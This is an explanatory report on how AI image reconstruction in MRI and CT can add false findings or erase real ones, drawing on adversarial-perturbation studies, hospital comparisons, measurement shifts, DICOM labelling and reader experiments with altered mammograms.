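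Training on real scans does not automatically solve this problem. When developers create the input by deleting measurements from a complete scan, the remaining measurements match the reference image exactly, including its noise, so the network never trains on input containing noise that the reference lacks. Genzel and colleagues suggest adding more noise to the input during training.

The sampling pattern also affects stability. When Genzel and colleagues replaced spokes through the centre of k-space with parallel lines, both total variation and their network became easier to disrupt, even though the new pattern collected more data (23% against 17%). Parallel lines leave certain striped features close to the null space. If a comparison uses a different sampling pattern for each method, any difference in stability may be due to the patterns rather than the methods.

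### Perturbing the part of the image that matters

In the knee scans that Genzel and colleagues attacked, the middle of the joint stayed largely intact, while small false vessels appeared in the surrounding fat. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, doubted that this was reassuring, because the attack was designed to produce the largest error anywhere in the image. They designed their own attack to damage only the areas that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

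Researchers attacked a U-Net and E2E-VarNet at fourfold and eightfold acceleration. The perturbation was at most 2.5% of each coil's signal, similar in overall size to the scanner's noise. As the perturbation grew, image quality fell at about the same rate for both networks, though E2E-VarNet made better images throughout.

A senior radiologist examined some of the results. In a patient with a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, a 2% perturbation at eightfold acceleration changed how the injury looked. The U-Net's reconstruction showed a thick, swollen ligament that could pass for an acute injury, while E2E-VarNet's showed what could pass for an old tear. In another knee, the perturbation made a ruptured ligament look more even, so a reader might have missed the rupture. Attacking that whole image instead of the marked area affected the ligament much less.

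The researchers then rotated the knee by up to 5 degrees instead of adding noise, reconstructed the scan, and rotated the image back for comparison. At 4.9 degrees, a sprained ligament looked fuzzy enough in the U-Net's image to suggest a tear, while the image from complete measurements barely changed. The rotations did less damage than the noise, but they are more worrying for everyday care because a patient could lie at a harmful angle by chance. A harmful noise pattern requires a particular combination of thousands of values, whereas a rotation is a single number, and a fair range of angles lowered the image quality.

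Morshuis and colleagues had to shrink both networks to fit their computers, and they did not attack a conventional method. Their work shows that tailored perturbations can change a diagnosis, but not that AI reconstruction is more vulnerable to this than conventional methods are.

Stable reconstruction would not protect every later step. Genzel and colleagues used a second network to identify digits in reconstructed images. Small perturbations made it choose the wrong digit even when a person could still read the right one, both with AI reconstruction and with total variation. A hospital program that classifies scans before anyone looks at them could have the same weakness.

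### Forcing one chosen detail into the image

In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues published a more controlled attack, designed to add one chosen detail and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Earlier attacks were designed to cause the largest possible error. They tested the new attack on pretrained U-Net and E2E-VarNet models, using fastMRI knee and brain scans.

The program first reconstructs the normal scan, Ψ(y), and draws a short white line in the middle to make a target image t. It then looks for a change δ to the raw data y that minimises

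‖m ⊙ (Ψ(y + δ) − t)‖² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (Ψ(y + δ) − Ψ(y))‖² / ‖1 − m‖₁

The mask m is 1 where the line should appear and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the line is present, and the second is small when the rest of the image has not changed. Dividing by the size of each region stops the large background from outweighing the short line. The program takes 150 small steps and can change the real part of each k-space sample by at most one millionth, in the data's units.

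Buğday and colleagues measured the changes by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the brightest possible pixel with the typical difference between two images on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 20 decibels (dB) means the typical difference is ten times as large. They measured the input change by comparing zero-filled images made from the raw data before and after the perturbation, and the output change by comparing the network's two reconstructions.

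| Network and scans | PSNR of inputs | PSNR of outputs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knees | 55.60 dB | 34.24 dB | 21.36 dB |
| U-Net, multi-coil knees | 50.35 dB | 28.48 dB | 21.87 dB |
| U-Net, multi-coil brains | 61.72 dB | 26.00 dB | 35.72 dB |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knees | 50.69 dB | 31.70 dB | 18.99 dB |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brains | 60.10 dB | 41.72 dB | 18.38 dB |

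For the U-Net on brain scans, the typical difference grew from less than 0.1% of full brightness to about 5%, even though the two input images looked the same to the eye. E2E-VarNet was less affected than the U-Net on both kinds of multi-coil scan, but it still magnified the difference about eight or nine times.

The attack was better at causing believable damage than at placing one detail precisely. If it had changed only the short line, the output PSNR would have stayed high, but PSNR was low because other parts of the images changed too. The joint changed shape in some knee images, and some brain images gained folds that did not exist.

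The inserted detail was a drawn line, not a tear or a tumour. Buğday and colleagues suggest copying real abnormalities from other scans as a next step. They judged themselves whether the distortions looked biologically plausible and did not report a radiologist's opinion. Their published pseudocode also forces the real part of the data to lie between 0 and 1, although raw MRI data normally include negative values. The paper does not explain this step, so a repeat of the experiment by another group would be useful.

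The researchers did not compute a perturbation for any conventional method. They used total variation only in a separate attempt to detect the altered scans, and they expected on theoretical grounds that it would not hallucinate. Given the experiments of 2020 to 2022, that is a poor assumption. The researchers' results are strong evidence that two widely studied networks can be unstable, but they are not evidence about whether the older methods are more stable.

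### What a more stable network costs

In adversarial training, a program searches for a worst-case perturbation of each training scan, and developers adjust the network to reconstruct the scan correctly despite it. The search makes training slow and computationally demanding. Jittering, which adds ordinary random noise to the training measurements, requires much less computation.

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, compared the two. For a simplified denoising problem, they proved that jittering with the right amount of noise gives the same result as training against the worst case. They also worked out the cost. If S is the energy of the signal, N is the energy of the noise that cannot be separated from it, and ε is the size of the perturbation the method must withstand, the average error on scans with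 no perturbation is

S × N / (S + N − ε²)

With S = 1 and N = 0.1, the error is 0.091 without protection. Protecting against a perturbation one-tenth the size of the signal raises the error only slightly, to 0.092. Protecting against a perturbation half the size of the signal raises it to 0.118, nearly 30% above the unprotected error.

This formula covers denoising, where no measurements are missing. When the researchers trained U-Nets for accelerated MRI, jittering still made them considerably more robust, but it could fall short of adversarial training. Alaifari and colleagues point out that networks trained with noise become worse at recovering features unlike those in their training data, which in a hospital might include a rare tumour. Average error can hide this drawback.

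Developers can also train a network to handle changes in how the scanner samples k-space. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) describes a program that shifts the sampling path, or swaps a few sampled and unsampled points, in the way that most increases the network's error. This training is meant to prepare a network for milder faults on unfamiliar scanners and does not reproduce any particular malfunction.

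Adversarial training does not guarantee stability, because its search for the worst perturbation may miss it. Some networks do have a mathematical guarantee, and *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) gives FIRENET as an example. If an image needs only a limited number of wavelet coefficients at each scale, an algorithm can build a FIRENET that is both stable and accurate, and the theory gives the number of measurements and network layers required. Compressed sensing relies on a similar assumption, so the guarantee has much the same limits.

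Without such an assumption, the prospects are more limited. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) proves that networks can be very robust when the measurements are noisy, but states that high accuracy is often unattainable when noise is very low. That may be acceptable for a low-dose CT scan, where noise limits the image anyway, but less so for a scan meant to show very fine detail.

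### Worst-case and random noise

Random scanner noise does less damage than a tailored perturbation of the same size, because it spreads over all patterns of change instead of concentrating on a harmful one. The knee scans that Genzel and colleagues simulated had 17,178 measurements. If only one pattern of changes across those measurements were harmful, on average only about 1/131 of the noise's strength (one divided by the square root of 17,178) would fall on it. The noise would have to be about 131 times stronger than the tailored perturbation to do the same damage. Real methods have many harmful patterns, which makes the difference smaller but does not eliminate it.

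The experiments support this. Genzel and colleagues found that random noise did far less harm than tailored perturbations of the same size, and that the difference was similar for networks and total variation. At medium and high levels of random noise, the networks produced more accurate images than total variation did. Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone could easily cause hallucinations in practice, but they tested only computed perturbations.

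Antun and colleagues changed their emphasis on whether the artifacts are rare. In the preprint, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), they wrote that the artifacts might or might not be rare. In the 2020 version, they added that instabilities are not necessarily rare, because one artifact remained after they added random noise to the perturbation that had caused it. A neighbourhood of similar perturbations must therefore be harmful. However, the experiment, like the later theorems, does not show how likely ordinary noise is to fall within that neighbourhood.

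Darestani and colleagues mention failing coils, drift in the magnet and patient movement, all of which change many measurements in a coordinated way. Although these problems are not deliberate attacks, they are more likely than random noise to resemble a harmful pattern, and the rotation experiment suggests that some of them do.

A fair comparison would start with complete multi-coil scans of patients whose injuries or tumours had been confirmed in surgery. Researchers would remove the measurements that hospitals skip at twofold to fourfold acceleration, then reconstruct each scan with a commercial network and with the conventional method it replaced. They would compute perturbations separately for each method, using several search programs and the same size limit, set in multiples of the scanner's measured noise. Radiologists who did not know which method produced each image would then record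 whether the diagnosis changed and whether any false detail looked real.

Researchers could also test the same scans thousands of times with random noise, slight rotations and simulated coil faults, and count how often each method changed a diagnosis with no attacker involved. That rate matters more to most patients than the worst case. Outside researchers could measure it by running a product repeatedly. But the most efficient searches for tailored perturbations trace errors back through the network, so to run those, researchers would need manufacturers to give them access to its internal workings.

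## How often does clinical use produce false or missing findings?

Nobody knows how often AI reconstruction changes a diagnosis in ordinary hospital work. A radiologist usually needs a slower, conventional scan of the same patient to recognise a false or missing finding, but hospitals adopt AI reconstruction so that they can stop making those scans. Most of the evidence therefore comes from hospitals that made both kinds of image for a while. These comparisons confirm that commercial products can put false detail into real patients' images, but the studies are small and few of them checked the findings against surgery or another independent test.

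### The Bern hip case

The man in Bern whose hip scans differed was 30 and otherwise healthy. An orthopaedic surgeon had referred him for pain in his right hip. Doctors injected contrast fluid into the joint and scanned it while an 18 kg load pulled on the leg to separate the joint surfaces. The scanner made two series of images in the same plane, and Siemens' Deep Resolve Boost reconstructed the faster series.

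On the conventional series, Bosbach and colleagues saw an intact joint with no unusual wear for the man's age. On the AI series, they saw cartilage delamination (cartilage peeling away from the bone) and a diffuse cartilage defect on the upper outer part of the femoral head. The damage appeared on every image from 5 to at least 15, which spans about two centimetres of the joint at a slice thickness of 2 mm.

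If the hospital had run only the fast scan, nobody would have had much reason to doubt the defect. A radiologist might dismiss a mark on a single slice as an artifact, but this one appeared on eleven neighbouring slices, which made it look like real anatomy. It would also have explained the patient's pain, and the report would have gone to a surgeon.

The two series differed in more than the reconstruction method, however.

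| Setting | Conventional series | AI series |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 3 min 3 s | 2 min 3 s |
| Acceleration factor | 2 | 3 |
| Repeats averaged together | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel size | 0.44 × 0.63 mm | 0.24 × 0.27 mm |

Each pixel in the AI series covered less than a quarter of the area, so it received less than a quarter of the signal. The scanner also took each measurement once instead of averaging two. The network therefore had to remove far more noise than the modest rise in acceleration alone would cause, and less demanding settings might have given a correct image.

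The smaller pixels also mean the defect could have been real, since a thin split in the cartilage could show up at a quarter of a millimetre and blur away at half a millimetre. Bosbach and colleagues took the conventional scan as the truth and did not report an arthroscopy. They are probably right that the defect was false, because such extensive damage should have left some sign on the conventional images too.

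Reconstructing the fast scan's raw data conventionally would have been a better test. If the defect had still appeared, the network could not have been its only source, and if it had disappeared, the network would have been the most likely source. Bosbach and colleagues published both series of finished images, so other radiologists can check their reading but cannot repeat the reconstruction. When they submitted the case in April 2024, they knew of no published study of Boost, although hospitals were already using it on patients.

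### New artifacts in brain scans

Neuroradiologists at the same hospital have since evaluated Boost more systematically. *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, American Journal of Neuroradiology) compared accelerated brain scans that used Boost with standard ones. The hospital's University Institute of Diagnostic and Interventional Neuroradiology says the researchers judged whether the outline of each anatomical structure was better, unchanged or worse.

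In the main results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases, and their quality was at least as good as that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. (A sequence is a series of images with one kind of contrast, and a brain examination usually includes several.) However, the accelerated scans showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly. Artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8%, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter.

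If these percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80% of the sequences contained a new artifact yet had overall quality no worse than the standard scan. Good quality ratings, which make up much of the published evidence for these products, therefore don't rule out frequent new artifacts.

Some of the artifacts resembled disease. In two patients, the accelerated images looked slightly better and less noisy than the standard ones but had new abnormal-looking areas in the temporal lobes. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed that these were not lesions.

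Iagaru and colleagues cite the evaluation as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but its figures do not establish that because they include every new artifact, however unconvincing. The faster scan itself may also have caused some of the new artifacts, since undersampling causes artifacts under conventional reconstruction too.

A new artifact leads to a wrong diagnosis only if it looks like disease, no other sequence contradicts it, and the radiologist believes it. Radiologists read the sequences of an examination together, and in those two patients the other images resolved the uncertainty. The 84.8% figure covers only the appearance of new artifacts.

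Other studies have found fewer artifacts with AI than without it. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* reports this for 166 patients who had both a conventional abdominal scan and a faster AI scan. *Deep learning-based acceleration and denoising of 0.55T MRI* reports the same for patients with a benign tumour of the balance nerve, scanned with an unusually weak magnet.

These results do not necessarily contradict the Bern evaluation. Readers in the weak-magnet study scored each image from 1 (severe artifacts) to 4 (optimal quality without artifacts), which measures how much artifacts spoil the image as a whole. The Bern team also recorded whether any new artifacts had appeared. A network that removes most of the noise but adds one false spot would score well in the weak-magnet study despite doing badly on the Bern team's check for new artifacts.

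The hospital comparisons use separate fast and slow scans, so patient movement or different scanner settings could explain a discrepancy. The 2020 fastMRI challenge avoided this problem by using the same scan for both images. Its organisers deleted part of the complete raw data from clinical scanners, asked contestants to reconstruct the images, and used the complete scan as the reference. According to Iagaru and colleagues, even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. The false feature that XPDNet produced at fourfold acceleration came from this contest. However, these results concern competition entries, and hospitals may use different networks at lower acceleration.

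### Tumours that only some readers saw

Brain scans soon after tumour surgery are a demanding test because air, metal and displaced tissue distort the signal, and doctors need to know whether any tumour remains. In *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025) studied 33 patients in Tübingen within 48 hours of surgery. Each patient had a conventional scan at twofold acceleration and another at fourfold acceleration with Boost. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist then looked for remaining tumour on both scans.

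On the weaker of the hospital's two scanners (1.5 tesla), the neurosurgeon saw tumour only on the AI images in four patients, the radiation oncologist in two, the neuro-oncologist in one and the neuroradiologist in none. On the 3-tesla scanner, only the neurosurgeon did so, in one patient. None of the four doctors saw tumour only on the conventional images.

These extra findings could be real tumour that the conventional scan had obscured, or healthy tissue that the AI images made look suspicious. Ruff and colleagues had no independent test for remaining tumour, so they could not tell which. They write that AI partly improved tumour perception among the doctors who were not neuroradiologists, but that some readers may have overinterpreted the images. Overinterpretation deserves at least as much weight, because the neuroradiologist gained no findings from the AI scans.

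The network may not have caused all of these differences. At 1.5 tesla, the two protocols used different types of sequence for the images on which doctors look for tumour that has absorbed contrast agent, because Boost did not support the conventional type. The two sets of images would therefore have looked different with any reconstruction method.

The disagreement was barely visible in the usual measures of quality. Readers preferred the set of AI images in 91% of comparisons at 1.5 tesla and 97% at 3 tesla. The average structural similarity (SSIM) between AI and conventional images was at least 0.98 for every type of sequence, where 1 is a perfect match. A related score that gives more weight to edges and fine features averaged only 0.66 to 0.85.

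False lesions have also appeared with a product that enhances finished images. *Deep-Learning Based Contrast Boosting Improves Lesion Visualization and Image Quality* describes FDA-cleared software that makes injected contrast agent look stronger on brain scans. Three radiologists reviewed the scans of 110 patients and found lesions easier to see on the boosted images, rating them 3.73 out of 4 on average, against 3.16 for the standard ones. Some boosted images contained false lesions, but the radiologists ruled out every one by comparing the boosted images with the standard ones.

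That result supports keeping the original series, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining risk is negligible. Finding no uncorrected false lesions in 110 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. The radiologists also viewed both versions side by side and had instructions to record false lesions, which would make them more alert than usual.

Few studies have an independent reference that would reveal both added and missing lesions. One exception is *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), which used a different kind of MRI sequence to locate microbleeds, tiny traces of old bleeding in the brain, in 69 patients. A reconstruction network that also raises the resolution improved detection of the microbleeds. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and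 detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement for brain metastases in 47 patients. However, both studies compared super-resolution with ordinary AI reconstruction, so they don't show how either compares with a conventional method.

### Faint lesions in low-dose CT

In CT, the main worry is that small lesions will disappear. A liver metastasis can be almost the same shade of grey as the liver around it, and noise makes the difference harder to see. Noise is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so a scan at a quarter of the dose is about twice as noisy. A lesion of a given size then has to differ from the liver twice as much to be equally visible.

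A network can make such an image look smooth again, but it has to treat each faint smudge as either noise or tissue. If it removes a smudge that was a small metastasis, that patch of liver looks clean. With a noisy conventional image, the radiologist could at least have seen that small lesions might be hidden.

Researchers have tested AI reconstruction on phantoms, which are dummies containing artificial lesions at known positions. They have generally found faint lesions easier to detect with AI reconstruction than with filtered backprojection at the same dose. But the artificial lesions usually have simple shapes and sit in fairly uniform material, whereas a real liver has blood vessels and varied tissue.

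Studies of patients have to report detection by lesion size, because the overall rate can hide a larger drop in detection of small lesions. Suppose a group of patients has 80 large metastases and 20 small ones. If readers find all the large ones at both full and low dose, but find 15 of the small ones at full dose and only 10 at low dose, overall detection falls from 95% to 90%, while detection of small metastases falls from 75% to 50%. The additional missed metastases matter because a surgeon may decide whether to operate based on how many there are and where they are.

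### Shifts in measurements

AI reconstruction can also change a measurement without adding or removing anything a radiologist would notice. Cao and colleagues scanned the brains of 74 healthy adults and reconstructed the images both conventionally and with GE's AIR Recon DL. Automatic software measured less total brain volume and white matter in the AIR Recon DL images than in the conventional ones, but more grey matter and larger fluid spaces. It also measured a thicker cortex, the brain's outer layer, in many regions.

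The hippocampus on each side measured 0.15 millilitres larger with AIR Recon DL, an increase of almost 4%. Doctors measure this structure because it shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. If a patient's hippocampus lost 4% of its volume between two scans and the hospital switched to AIR Recon DL before the second, the measured volume would barely change. A patient who moved to a hospital without the product could appear to have lost 4% when the actual volume had not changed.

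The true volumes were unknown, so the conventional images might have been the less accurate ones. Which method is more accurate hardly matters for a patient having repeated scans, because a constant bias cancels out when doctors compare two scans. Changing the method between scans introduces a difference that does not cancel out, so Cao and colleagues recommend using consistent reconstruction methods for such comparisons.

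*Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI* compared AI and conventional scans of 10 volunteers and 22 patients and reports no significant difference in the volume of any brain region, although the AI scans took about half as long. With 32 participants, the researchers could easily have missed shifts as small as those Cao and colleagues found. Differences in scan settings or measuring software might also explain why the results differ.

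One possible cause of such shifts is that networks sharpen edges. Measuring software uses the change in brightness between tissues to locate the boundary, so a sharper edge can move it slightly. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, a 2026 study of eye socket scans, found that readers generally saw sharper edges in the AI images. For detail inside those edges, one reader preferred the AI images in several series, while the other gave them lower scores. Neither reader's confidence in detecting abnormalities changed.

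Other measurements have shifted too. In the abdominal study of 166 patients, AI reconstruction significantly changed radiomic features, which are numerical descriptions of an image's contrast and texture. Some programs use these features to classify tumours, and a program developed on conventional images could give a different answer for the same patient when used on AI-reconstructed images. *Two Minute Deep Learning Brain Quantitative Mapping*, a trade-press report, describes a super-resolution network that moderately underestimated T2, a measure of how quickly the MRI signal fades in a tissue. Some of the low values were in areas damaged by stroke, though the differences in lesions were not statistically significant. The network's values for T1, another tissue property, agreed very well with those from routine scans.

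### Unfamiliar patients and scanners

Haller and colleagues note that AI acceleration can work with practically every MRI sequence, body region and disease. The training data are unlikely to cover all of these. According to Ruff and colleagues, Siemens trained Boost on more than 25,000 image slices from volunteers, scanned on various Siemens 1.5- and 3-tesla machines.

The scanner in the Bern hip case ran the same generation of Siemens software, XA50. Volunteers are unlikely to have contrast fluid injected into a hip joint while a weight pulls on the leg, so the network had probably been trained on few or no joints like this one. That could have contributed to the false defect, although the demanding scan settings alone could have caused it. The Tübingen patients had fresh surgical cavities, so they were also unlike volunteers, yet the neuroradiologist never found tumour that appeared only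 on the AI images. Unfamiliar anatomy does not always lead to false findings, perhaps because Boost repeatedly compares its image with the measurements from the patient's own scan.

Bosbach and colleagues wanted researchers to have access to the training data so that they could look for gaps in it. They asked whether a network trained on adults works equally well for children, whether regional differences between patients matter, and how a network would respond to a disease that no textbook describes.

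Even large collections of scans contain few examples of some conditions. Iagaru and colleagues note that annotators marked enlarged ventricles in only 38 of the thousands of patients in the fastMRI brain collection. Training minimizes average error, so a network can score well even if it reconstructs those 38 patients' scans badly.

Higher acceleration makes errors on rare features more likely, because the fewer measurements the scanner takes, the more the image depends on what was common in the training data. In the prostate study, cancer detection declined at higher acceleration, which fits this explanation, but the decline was too uncertain to confirm it. Cao and colleagues found shifts when only the reconstruction method changed, which suggests that a low acceleration factor doesn't remove every risk.

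The evidence on children is mixed. *Deep learning improves image quality in motion-robust and sedation-free pediatric brain MRI* (Baz, Bendella and colleagues) found that combining a network with compressed sensing gave better images than compressed sensing alone. However, a U-Net trained on adults lost most of its advantage on children's brains, and readers of fast AI knee scans missed many injuries in young patients. Those injuries may be hard to judge with any method because children's joints are thinner and still growing.

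A new scanner can change the input as much as a new kind of patient can. Field strength, receiver coils and sequence settings all affect noise and contrast, and the readers in Tübingen disagreed more often at 1.5 tesla than at 3. The good results on the 0.55-tesla scanner show that AI can work on unusual hardware, but not whether a network developed for one machine will work on another without adjustment.

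### Why incident reports do not give a rate

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. A radiologist who notices a false structure that harmed nobody can report it but does not have to.

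An imaging error reaches the regulator only if someone notices it, traces it to the reconstruction and decides it was serious enough to report. Each step is unlikely. If the man in Bern had been scanned only with the fast protocol and then operated on, the surgeon would have found healthy cartilage and might well have blamed the radiologist for misreading the scan.

Missing lesions are even less likely to lead to a report. If a network erases a small tumour and the patient returns a year later with a larger one, the doctors will probably assume that it grew after the first scan. To check, someone would have to reconstruct that scan from the raw data by a conventional method, but hospitals normally keep only the finished images, in which the tissue would look healthy.

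Published cases are also an unreliable guide to how often errors occur. The hip case was published because it was striking and the hospital had made both series. Hospitals that see no errors have little reason to publish, and those that run only the fast protocol may have errors without knowing it.

Even a complete count of errors would not give an error rate without the number of examinations that used the software. GE's rough estimate is that AIR Recon DL has been used for more than 80 million patients. At that scale, an error that changed the diagnosis in one patient in a million would have affected about 80 people, and one in 10,000 about 8,000.

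Measuring how often errors occur takes a larger study than finding a single error. If errors affected one patient in 1,000, comparing 10,000 patients' AI images with a reliable reference would identify about ten affected patients, and the statistical uncertainty in the estimated rate would still range from about one in 2,000 to one in 500.

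## Does anyone check the image before it is used?

Radiologists look at most scans before other doctors act on them, so they have a chance to catch errors that product trials missed. In the talk where he warned the European Congress of Radiology about tampering, Renato Cuocolo called the radiologist "the ultimate security layer", according to AuntMinnieEurope. He also said that radiologists need training to recognise errors specific to AI. Whether they catch an error depends on what they can compare the image with and whether anything in it looks wrong.

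### What reaches the radiologist's screen

The radiologist normally receives only the processed images. The raw data stay on the scanner until it deletes them. A conventional reconstruction exists only if the hospital set the scanner to make one, and the images from before enhancement exist only if the hospital kept them.

Every DICOM file has a header, a list of labelled fields for details such as the patient's name and the scanner settings. The header could also show that a network produced the image, but for CT, DICOM (2026) defines only two terms for the reconstruction algorithm field, one for filtered backprojection and one for iterative reconstruction. Its matching code list, which dates from 2013, has the same two entries. Manufacturers can add their own terms, so a CT header may mention AI, but there is no standard term for viewing software to search for.

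GE records the strength of its AI reconstruction in MRI headers. *GE private DICOM tags for MRI* (Shea, 2025) lists a field called Recon DL Strength, with a value of low, medium or high. The field is private, meaning GE defined it and another company's viewer may not display it. Shea, an MRI scientist at Loyola Medicine, recommends looking up such fields in the manufacturers' technical documents, which contain much irrelevant detail. A physicist checking a scanner might do that, but a radiologist with a full list of scans to read probably would not.

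Neither of two recent additions to the DICOM standard, one of them only proposed, would reliably tell a reader that AI had processed an image. *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced an optional mark for artificial images, such as those made for training software. It distinguishes these from images reconstructed from a scanner's data, so an AI-reconstructed scan would not normally carry the mark, even if it contained a false lesion. *Add metal artifact reduction metadata in CT* (2026) says the standard had no explicit way to record the use of software that removes streaks around metal implants. It proposes an optional yes-or-no field and a code for AI-based methods, but if the field is missing, the reader still won't know whether such software was used.

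Readers cannot reliably tell by looking at an image whether AI has enhanced it. In *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes*, readers judged whether each head CT image was AI-enhanced. They were right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and individual readers ranged from 57% to 81%. They mistook a third of the conventional images for AI-enhanced ones.

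Switching the processing off is also difficult by this stage. Granstedt and colleagues note that a radiologist who thinks conventional smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off. *AI in clinical MRI* describes some control in AI products too, with a low, medium or high setting that the radiologist can select. But the setting takes effect during reconstruction, so changing it for a patient who has already left requires the raw data. In practice, whoever sets up the scanning protocol usually makes the choice. In a UK survey by Peplinski, Adams and colleagues, radiographers, radiologists and physicists all wanted more published information about the manufacturers' AI reconstruction software.

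### A good-looking image with a lesion missing

The reader of a routine scan has no reference image, and Granstedt and colleagues argue that some hallucinations may be impossible to identify without one.

In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, another paper from the same FDA laboratory, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) added an artificial lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed it conventionally and with a U-Net. Both images showed the lesion at fourfold acceleration, but neither did at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have rejected it, while the U-Net's looked good enough for a diagnosis.

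The conventional method also lost the lesion, so the network did not cause the loss in this example. But the network did remove the visible signs that the scan had collected too little data. An automatic score would not have helped, because the U-Net image without the lesion had a lower average error than the conventional fourfold image that showed it. However, Delfino and colleagues did not test readers on these images, and a single simulated lesion can't show how often this happens.

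They also cite a study by Jensen and colleagues that did test readers, on CT scans of liver metastases. Three readers rated the quality of reduced-dose AI images slightly higher on average than that of standard-dose images made by filtered backprojection (3.6 versus 3.4 out of 5), but they found only 136 of 161 metastases on the AI images, compared with 159 on the standard ones. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so the lower dose may have caused many of the misses.

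This could be a form of over-reliance, in which people trust an AI's output more than they should. Granstedt and colleagues cite research showing that AI errors can sway human judgment and that clinicians can take on a model's biases. A doctor can look at the image and disagree when a program marks a suspicious spot, but has no separate evidence for checking an image that the program made.

Delfino and colleagues expect readers to be less alert to an image's limits if they do not know that AI enhanced it. The liver study does not establish this, since the metastases its readers missed may no longer have been visible. A direct test would show two groups of radiologists the same AI images and tell only one group how the images were made. Experience probably matters too. In Tübingen, three of the doctors sometimes saw tumour only on the AI images, but the neuroradiologist never did.

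### What other sequences and earlier scans can catch

Radiologists rarely judge an image in isolation. An MRI examination contains several sequences, the archive may hold earlier scans, and the referral gives the patient's symptoms. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, expect such information to expose an image that someone has replaced entirely, but consider a targeted change to the patient's own image harder to catch.

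Comparing images exposed the false lesions in the Bern brain scans and in the contrast-boosting study. Each sequence has its own measurements, so a false structure in one is unlikely to appear in the same place in another.

All of those errors added something to the image, which attracts attention and prompts a radiologist to look for confirmation. Radiologists have no such prompt to check a patch of healthy-looking tissue. An earlier scan can even make a missing lesion harder to suspect, because if a tumour has appeared since last year and the network erases it, the two scans will match. Other sequences help only if the lesion is visible on them.

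The patient's history can mislead too, as the hip pain could have in the Bern case. But if a patient's symptoms continue after a scan that shows nothing wrong, a doctor may order another test. People attending screening often have no symptoms to prompt a second test.

### Experiments with altered mammograms

Several groups have tested whether radiologists can recognise false images, though none used errors from a reconstruction network. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018) trained a generative network to make healthy breasts appear cancerous in mammograms, and cancerous breasts appear healthy. Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and judged whether a computer had modified it. The researchers scored both tasks by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

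In the first experiment, with images of only 256 by 256 pixels, the radiologists scored 0.66, 0.48 and 0.50 at recognising altered images. In the second, the images had about three times as many pixels and the radiologists knew what kinds of artifact to expect. Their scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.97. But their scores for detecting cancer, judged against what the original image showed, still fell from 0.77–0.84 on unaltered images to 0.59–0.69 on altered ones.

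A radiologist who recognises an altered image still cannot tell what it showed before. In a clinic, however, they could ask for a new scan, so the fall in cancer detection overstates the harm where the alteration is obvious. The high recognition scores may also reflect flaws in an early generative network, which left a visible grid pattern in Becker's larger images. Real mammograms have about 100 times as many pixels as Becker's images.

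Zhou and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh made altered mammograms with nearly 12 times as many pixels as those in Becker's second experiment. Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They then studied 100 examples that showed the real image, the altered one and the difference between them, and repeated the test with 440 new images.

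| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Training clearly helped two of the five readers, but one of those two also began to reject more real images. The least experienced reader got worse at recognising altered images. Zhou and colleagues did not explain the examples they showed, so better teaching might help more.

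False alarms matter more in a hospital than in this test, because nearly all hospital images are genuine. Suppose someone had altered one mammogram in 1,000. Among 100,000 images, a reader who matched the best initial score, correctly identifying 71% of altered images and 94% of real ones, would catch 71 of the 100 altered images but wrongly suspect about 6,000 real ones. Only about one suspicion in 85 would be correct, and radiologists who followed up every one would soon stop trusting their suspicions.

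### Experiments with synthetic images

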